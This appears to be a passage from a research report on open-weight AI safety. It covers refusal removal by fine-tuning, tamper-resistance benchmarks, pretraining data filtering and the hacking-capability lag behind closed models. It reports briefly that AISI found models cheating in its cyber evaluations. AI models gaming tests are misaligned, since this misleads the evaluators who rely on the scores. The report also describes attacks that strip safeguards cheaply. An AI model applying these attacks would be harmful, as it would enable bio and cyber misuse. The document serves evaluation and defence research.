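The tests covered Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and a family of Qwen models from Alibaba. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest. Removing the models' refusals barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%.

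If compliance goes from 5% to 95% in both cases, the gap is about 0.50 for the smallest Llama and 0.77 for the largest. Knowledge probably grows more steeply than the gap, because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. Corrected for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest model and about 80% for the largest.

The gap widened with model size in both families, mainly because larger models contain more knowledge for an attacker to unlock. The released Llama models mostly scored low at every size, so their scores did not reveal this increase.

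The measure is rough because it combines dangerous requests with harmless exam questions, and a model that does well on the questions may still give poor answers to the requests. Fine-tuning also lowered the ratings of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. A second method, which needs no training, hardly affected quality.

### Shared benchmarks and newer defences

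By 2026, researchers had begun to build common tests, so that developers of a defence no longer had to choose the attacks used to test it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models kept refusing harmful requests under nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings. To exclude attacks that broke the model, they counted only results in which it kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test.

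An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The TAR defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before an attack, the model with TAR scored only 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

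Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. None withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two models. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences looked better against a weakened attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned Booster for this attack, it cut harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but on another the score fell only to 0.41. Safeguards like these could be worth including to protect ordinary users who accidentally damage a model's refusals, but a developer estimating the harm from determined attackers should assume that the safeguards will fail.

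TamperBench is a harsh test for TAR in one respect, because it covers refusals, where Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed only a small improvement. Its main experiments use models with up to 8 billion parameters, but in preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as their smaller versions.

*TamperTest*, another framework, measures a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. It summarizes the results in a single number, the tamper resistance integral. Tracking the whole process should make it easier to tell a safeguard that fails at once from one that weakens slowly, but the developer still has to work out how much time and money an attacker would need.

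New defences keep appearing. AntiDote, like TAR, trains a model at two levels against simulated attacks, and another proposal tries to lock a model by deforming the mathematical structure of its weights. Independent tests remain discouraging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks can work against defences of this kind. Other attacks need no fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that such methods raised attack success against recent defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

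People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity at much lower cost than retraining it. These attacks involve no training steps, so counting steps does not measure resistance to them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance.

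## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Safeguards added after training mostly hide what a model knows, so further training can bring the knowledge back. A developer could instead remove the dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch with and without text about dangerous biology. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Results from larger developers are less impressive. When the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026, the model remained very good at hacking.

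### How the filter worked

The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The filter had to process more than 400 million documents, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary for general readers. The first stage checks each document against a list of about 6,000 terms that are common in text about dangerous biology and rare elsewhere. To make the list, the researchers used a Meta model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents that the makers of the WMDP test had collected. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples classifies each remaining document as one to keep or drop.

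Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. It took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost roughly $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour.

The researchers made little use of the second stage for the two main filtered models. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, they dropped every document with two listed terms, 8.4% of the total, whether or not it was dangerous. They used the second stage for only one of the models, and only on the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The experiment therefore mainly tests a crude filter that discards a lot of harmless science. A more precise filter would discard less of it, but might also let more dangerous text through.

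All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens. The researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one and with copies of it protected by circuit breaking. This method, applied after training, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and worked inconsistently.

### What the filtered models knew

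A model can score 46% on the standard WMDP biology test, far above chance, by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and hides the options, and the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

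The filtered models did no better than chance when the options were hidden. When the options were visible, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the circuit-broken ones. Filtering did not appear to reduce performance on common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

The models were weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the standard biology test, and they say none of the models could compete with others of the same size. They also did not train the models to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The results show that a developer can keep a small model from learning a modest amount of specialised knowledge. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related material, which a 6.9-billion-parameter model is less able to do.

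### Putting the knowledge back

The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents they had used to build the list of terms. Two passes through the documents came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout. They also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, while the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking.

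The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be a bigger obstacle than computing, since the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

As a precaution, the researchers did not release the documents their filter removed, but an attacker could build a similar filter to collect dangerous documents instead of deleting them. This may be an easier way to get them, since much of the text that developers train on comes from the public web. The attacker would also collect a lot of harmless biology, and might miss knowledge that nobody has put online. How much a model would learn from such a collection is unknown, and it matters more to the value of filtering than the number of steps.

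The researchers also tried teaching the models false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the altered versions into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Giving the model the text

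A model can use a fact it never learned if someone puts that fact in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the researchers supplied the abstracts, the filtered models answered well, and so did the unfiltered model.

Circuit breaking largely prevented this because it disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

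This is a serious limitation for models that can search the web. A closed-weight developer can decide which searches to allow, and could limit access to a database of sensitive biology to customers it trusts. Someone running an open-weight model can connect any search tool or load a folder of papers onto the same machine.

O'Brien and colleagues answer that a model with a search tool may add little, since a person could use the same tool without the model. That seems too optimistic, because in the 2026 study of novices working on computer-based biology problems, people with models did far better than people with only the internet. But those models were not part of this kind of filtering experiment, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from knowledge learned in training and how much from the models' ability to find and explain information.

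The test with abstracts may also exaggerate the problem, because it gave the model the passage that contained the answer. Someone planning an attack has to know what to search for, choose between papers that disagree and notice when a step is missing. A model with no background in the subject might do this badly. A better test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and a problem that takes many papers to solve. If the filtered model did nearly as well, filtering would protect mainly against users who never connect a search tool.

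### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had already filtered gpt-oss's training data. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's model card, which describes removing harmful material before training, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Yet the version that OpenAI fine-tuned for harm came close to o3 in biology.

The filter certainly did not keep the model ignorant of biology. It appears to have had little effect, but measuring that effect would require an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. OpenAI's test also combined further biology training with access to outside text, the same combination that defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. The filter might have worked well against a less capable attacker. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had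 judged the result.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of its own models, one trained with and one without text that a classifier had flagged as useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In models described as medium-sized, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above the 25% expected from random guessing. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss.

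The effect is real but small, and the model knew little about the subject to begin with. The experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a filter. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on sample documents written by AI. The best used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a smaller model and tried having Claude check what it flagged. The extra check made the filter worse, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the sample documents were too unlike real training data. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work, so their result doesn't show how well the method would work after an open release.

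*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study from Anthropic and Stanford, is more encouraging. The researchers removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, which saves the harmless parts of a document that mentions something dangerous. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing, but it kept its abilities in related fields. The effect grew with model size, though one would expect it to shrink if larger models easily worked out what was missing. But the largest model was about a quarter of the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* and far smaller than the models that companies release.

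### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried removing data on hacking, rather than biology, from the training of a model roughly 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. It announced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general data used in mid-training, a stage between the main training and the final tuning, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

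According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot says it does not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the result with its own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as Node.js and the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the previous Kimi model and a rival open model from DeepSeek.

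| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data kept | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages. All four fit a test with 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If there are 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.66), so the drop from 90.5% to 81% is weak evidence that removing the data had any effect.

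If the scores are accurate, the model gained most of its hacking ability without the security data. The version that kept the data scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the released version, without the data, scored 47.7 points higher, or 83% of that gain. But percentages can understate a change near the top of a scale. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and the tasks it newly failed may be the hardest and most valuable to an attacker.

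K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3, but comparing the two is a poor measure of the filter. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more computing spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. Practice at writing code, using tools and carrying out long tasks would help with hacking even if none of it involved security.

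K3.1 Pro is also not a test of the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data throughout training. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Moonshot did not repeat K3's main training. Anything K3 had learned about hacking by then was still in the weights, and the later training could have made the model better at using it.

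Moonshot's results also don't show what happens when somebody fine-tunes the released weights. Restoring two lost tasks out of 21 might take little effort, because the model already has the coding skills and security exercises are easy to find. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in joint British and American government tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. If the same is true of K3.1 Pro, an attacker may not need to remove any refusals.

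The company defends the release by pointing out that closed models available for at least three months are better at hacking. AISI's outside test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives this some support. The released model matched an Anthropic model from June 2026 in simulated attacks on three computer networks, and neither completed a harder one. But AISI also calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level. A closed model is a generous baseline for an open release, because someone who wants to attack a network unobserved would otherwise use another open model. DeepSeek's model was ahead on Moonshot's test by one task out of 21, which is far too little to show that K3.1 Pro added nothing.

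### Facts and skills

The results may differ because a dangerous fact, such as which mutation changes a virus, appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them has little else to learn it from. Hacking draws on programming, persistence and logical reasoning, which a model learns from millions of harmless examples. If this explanation is right, a developer can remove dangerous facts without much damage to the model, but can remove hacking ability only by making the model worse at programming.

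O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish between knowledge and tendencies. Other researchers had filtered toxic and harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that filtering did not make them consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. A model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive, so removing examples of abuse does little to prevent it.

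OpenAI's work on gpt-oss also fits the explanation. A lack of general competence apparently limited the model's hacking ability, and filtering security text out of the training data would not affect that competence.

The studies can be put on a common scale with the measure that Chen and colleagues used:

Share kept = (score with filtering − chance) ÷ (score without filtering − chance)

| Experiment | Material removed | Test | Share kept |
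|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dangerous biology, throughout training | Questions with hidden options | About 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons text, in the main training | Multiple-choice questions | 67% |
| Maier, on Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security data, in later training | Writing working exploits | 90% |

The results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Moonshot's model was far larger, had already finished its main training, and was tested on long practical work instead of recall. Any of these differences could explain why it kept more of its ability. The first two experiments both concerned facts but had very different results, so the thoroughness of the filter probably matters a good deal too.

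Laboratory biology is partly a skill, so a novice needs help with troubleshooting as well as facts. If a model's ability to troubleshoot comes from general reasoning, a model trained on filtered data could fail every question on the WMDP benchmark and still help someone who supplies the relevant papers.

A developer could settle this by training four versions of one large model, differing only in their training data. One would include everything, one would leave out dangerous biology, one would leave out security material, and one would leave out an equal amount of unrelated technical text, to check that losing data does not itself cause the decline. The developer would then test each version's factual knowledge and practical skill in both fields. For security, the factual test could cover details of particular known flaws, and the practical test could involve finding new ones. For biology,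 the practical test could use raw results from harmless experiments that had gone wrong.

If the hypothesis is right, filtering should sharply lower the scores for facts in both fields and barely change the scores for practical work in either. If biology is simply easier to filter than hacking, both biology scores should fall and both security scores should stay about the same. The developer should also measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore each ability. A skill that depends on general competence should return after a few examples, while missing facts should take roughly as much training text as the model needed to learn them the first time.

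The main obstacle is that the experiment needs a large model. One with 7 billion parameters would probably fail to exploit the Linux kernel whatever its training data, so the practical tests would show no difference. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that such research is too expensive for most universities and nonprofits, and that the companies that could afford it reveal little about their training data. A cheaper version would follow Moonshot's method and remove material only from the later stages of training. Moonshot already has one pair of models for hacking, so it would need to make a matching pair for biology and run the same kinds of test on both pairs. That would show whether late filtering affects facts and skills differently, though a model whose main training included the dangerous text might keep both.

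## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Moonshot's defence of releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro relied on capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's capabilities. A long lag gives software companies and network owners time to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable model and strip its safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months. AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 had put it at 6 to 10 months.

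### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight hacking model when it came out. The first test had 70 short tasks, each covering one skill, such as exploiting a website, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
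|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

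The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

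The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. One Opus run costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs, so a comparison at equal cost might well show a shorter lag.

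### Turning scores into months

The calculation itself is simple:

Lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model that did about as well

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matches a closed model from February 2026, a gap of four months. On the simulated network, it matches Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. AISI's "4 to 7 months" is therefore the spread between two tests of one model rather than a margin of error.

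DeepSeek V4-Pro falls outside that range. It did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and already behind the frontier, so it trailed the frontier there by more than seven months. The evidence that the lag has shrunk since 2025 is therefore good for short tasks, where both models were 4 to 5 months behind, but weak for long attacks.

A lag also measures only the past, as the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. Defenders want to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. The two lengths of time will be the same only if open models keep catching up at the same speed. AISI warned about this in July because two closed models from April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, and no open model had yet matched them.

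In *Prediction*, Dborin used the past gap between open and closed models on a general index of ability to predict that a frontier open model would come out on December 3, 2026. Five days after that date, AISI reported that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held".

### What could bias the estimate

AISI made no special effort at elicitation (getting a model to show its full capability) and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, which would make the true lag shorter. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically for hacking, the model's scores hardly rose, which suggests that the underestimate may be small. But GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a long attack, and AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long task. Better supporting software might fix the second problem.

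Token limits could bias the result in either direction. When UK AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones. However, AISI has found that raising token limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. It also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could inflate the scores of open and closed models by different amounts.

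The small number of tests matters more. If the 70 short tasks are a random sample of hacking problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. For the eight expert tasks alone, it is about 35 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of that error, but two models described as "comparable" can still differ in ability. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

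Those networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. These easy conditions make the absolute results look more worrying than they should. Their effect on the lag is less clear, because they were the same for open and closed models. If staying hidden takes the kind of sustained planning at which GLM-5.2 was weak, the lag would be longer on a defended network.

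### Why other estimates differ

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, got results close to AISI's lower figure. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which implies a lag of four months. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months.

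CAISI combined scores from several benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam scoring. It assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI estimates both from a large table of which models solved which tasks, then rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. The method can compare models that did not take all the same tests. But it places each model on a single scale, and GLM-5.2 seems to be better at short tasks than at long ones. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found it strongest on short, bounded tasks.

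The measured lag can vary greatly with the choice of benchmark. On a graduate-level science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, so that test alone would show no lag behind Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, where models must build attacks from known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test, whose questions a developer could not have trained on.

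| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro, simulated network | Over 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, overall ability | 4 months on average |
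| Epoch AI | Best open model in late 2026, hacking | 6–7 months |

Of the last two figures, the first comes from the research group Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated the general lag at three months. The second comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry. Epoch AI found open models further behind in hacking than in general, while CAISI found the opposite. The two organisations used different benchmarks, and Epoch AI's general figure is an average over many months, while CAISI's describes one model. The lag is months rather than years in every estimate, but the estimates are too inconsistent to show whether open models are catching up faster in hacking than in other abilities.

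The nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, but Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI avoided this problem by testing closed models with their external filters switched off, which is the right way to compare what the models can do. But for an attacker who can't get past those filters, a weaker open model may already be more useful than the best closed one, and the lag overstates how long defenders have to prepare.

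CAISI's results also qualify the finding that GLM-5.2 refused nothing. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used published tricks to get around refusals. It never refused to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not state a malicious purpose.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI had planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once its weights were public, but instead tested it with CAISI shortly before their release. They ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs.

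In these results, the lag depends on the matching rule. By April, Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22 in AISI's tests, according to AppSec Adventures' summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The closest score to Kimi K3's 17 is that of Opus 4.6, from February, which puts the July model five months behind. If the match must instead be the first closed model to do at least as well, it is Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, and the lag is just over three months. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten runs.

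The best closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and neither figure measures how far Kimi K3 was from them. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of 41 flaws. If closed models have just improved suddenly, the lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi K3 solved its first multi-stage attack scenarios months after closed models did, and that the best closed models were still much more reliable over long operations. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on Irregular's scenarios at the end of 2025, and closed models solved their first ones in early 2026.

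In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks with stronger defences, which partly answers the objection to the earlier ones. The first imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine ran real-time antivirus software and that weaker login methods were disabled. Kimi K3.1 Pro took over this network in three of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in two, according to *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

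Mythos 5 dates from June, four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released and five before its weights were published. The five-month lag matters more for misuse that depends on a private copy. With only ten attempts each, the two models can be matched only roughly. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and two with a rate from 3% to 56%.

### How long defenders need

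AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Whether four or seven months is enough depends on how long the preparation takes:

Time exposed = time defenders need − lag

Suppose, with invented figures, that open-weight models trail closed ones by five months. A software company that takes two months to find and fix its flaws finishes before the open-weight models catch up, but a hospital that takes eight months to install the fixes is exposed for three months. With an eight-month lag, neither would be exposed, so a shorter lag harms the slowest defenders most. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos makes a similar point in The Next Web's article, saying that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

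Anthropic tried to use this window. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had similar abilities. The head start was clearly useful, but the number of flaws found does not measure how well prepared defenders were, because someone still has to write each fix and users have to install it. Organisations outside the programme also could not start searching for flaws with the same model.

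Published security fixes can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which an open model built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Against that kind of attack, defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and installing it, however long the capability lag is. According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has a similar concern that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

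AISI's study measures the lag but not the time defenders need. To measure both, researchers could take the software flaws that a new closed model finds and record when developers fix each one and when the update reaches 50% and 90% of affected machines. They could then compare those dates with the release date of an open model that can exploit the same flaws.

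## GLM-5.3 and what outside tests found

A developer can give defenders extra time by delaying the release of a finished model's weights. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and warned that the new model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights, while it tested the model with selected security partners and strengthened the safeguards. It published the weights before the end of August.

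Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, an approach in which a developer widens access step by step and can stop before the weights are public. A staged release could produce useful evidence because outsiders use the model while the developer can still withdraw it. However, Z.ai's review produced almost no evidence that anyone else can examine, and the most informative tests were published too late to stop the release.

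### What Z.ai disclosed

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on three tests related to hacking.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model on the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym | Build working attacks, with six hours per task | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 293 of 869 |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

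GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, but this is the least informative of the three results because all eight models on the card scored between 77% and 85%. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of the launch, also points out that CyberGym doesn't measure the ability to find vulnerabilities. The other two tests, which measure the ability to build attacks, show a much larger improvement over GLM-5.2 and a clear gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models.

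According to the card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's main training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another team with enough resources could have used them to build a similar model. Testing GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed that potential. Further training can evidently add far more hacking ability than it added to gpt-oss, though few attackers could match Z.ai's effort. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the training required more simulated workspaces than Z.ai's developers could build, so they had AI agents build some.

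Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company specifically trained the model to find flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them than it had intended.

Z.ai disclosed much less about the review. KrASIA reports that the company planned to initially limit the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and several Chinese security companies that helped Z.ai look for flaws in real software, but does not say whether they also reviewed the release. The model card does not mention the review or any resulting changes. Z.ai appears not to have published who took part, what they found,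 or how the released version differed from the one it announced.

The delay may not have covered the whole model family either. DeepLearning.AI's article reports that Z.ai had already published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still to come. The article does not say how good Flash is at hacking or whether anyone reviewed it.

Z.ai had a lot of money at stake when it judged its own product. KrASIA reported that by late June, Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% since their January listing, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. Cancelling a release would probably have disappointed investors.

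### Building attacks from known flaws

CAISI published the first major outside assessment on September 17, about three weeks after the weights came out. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it around four months behind leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI had found the same lag for GLM-5.2.

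Anthropic's assessment followed on September 29. Fasano and colleagues counted 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from GLM-5.3 doing about three percentage points better to six points worse. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The two models therefore seem similar at this task, but the test can't establish which is better.

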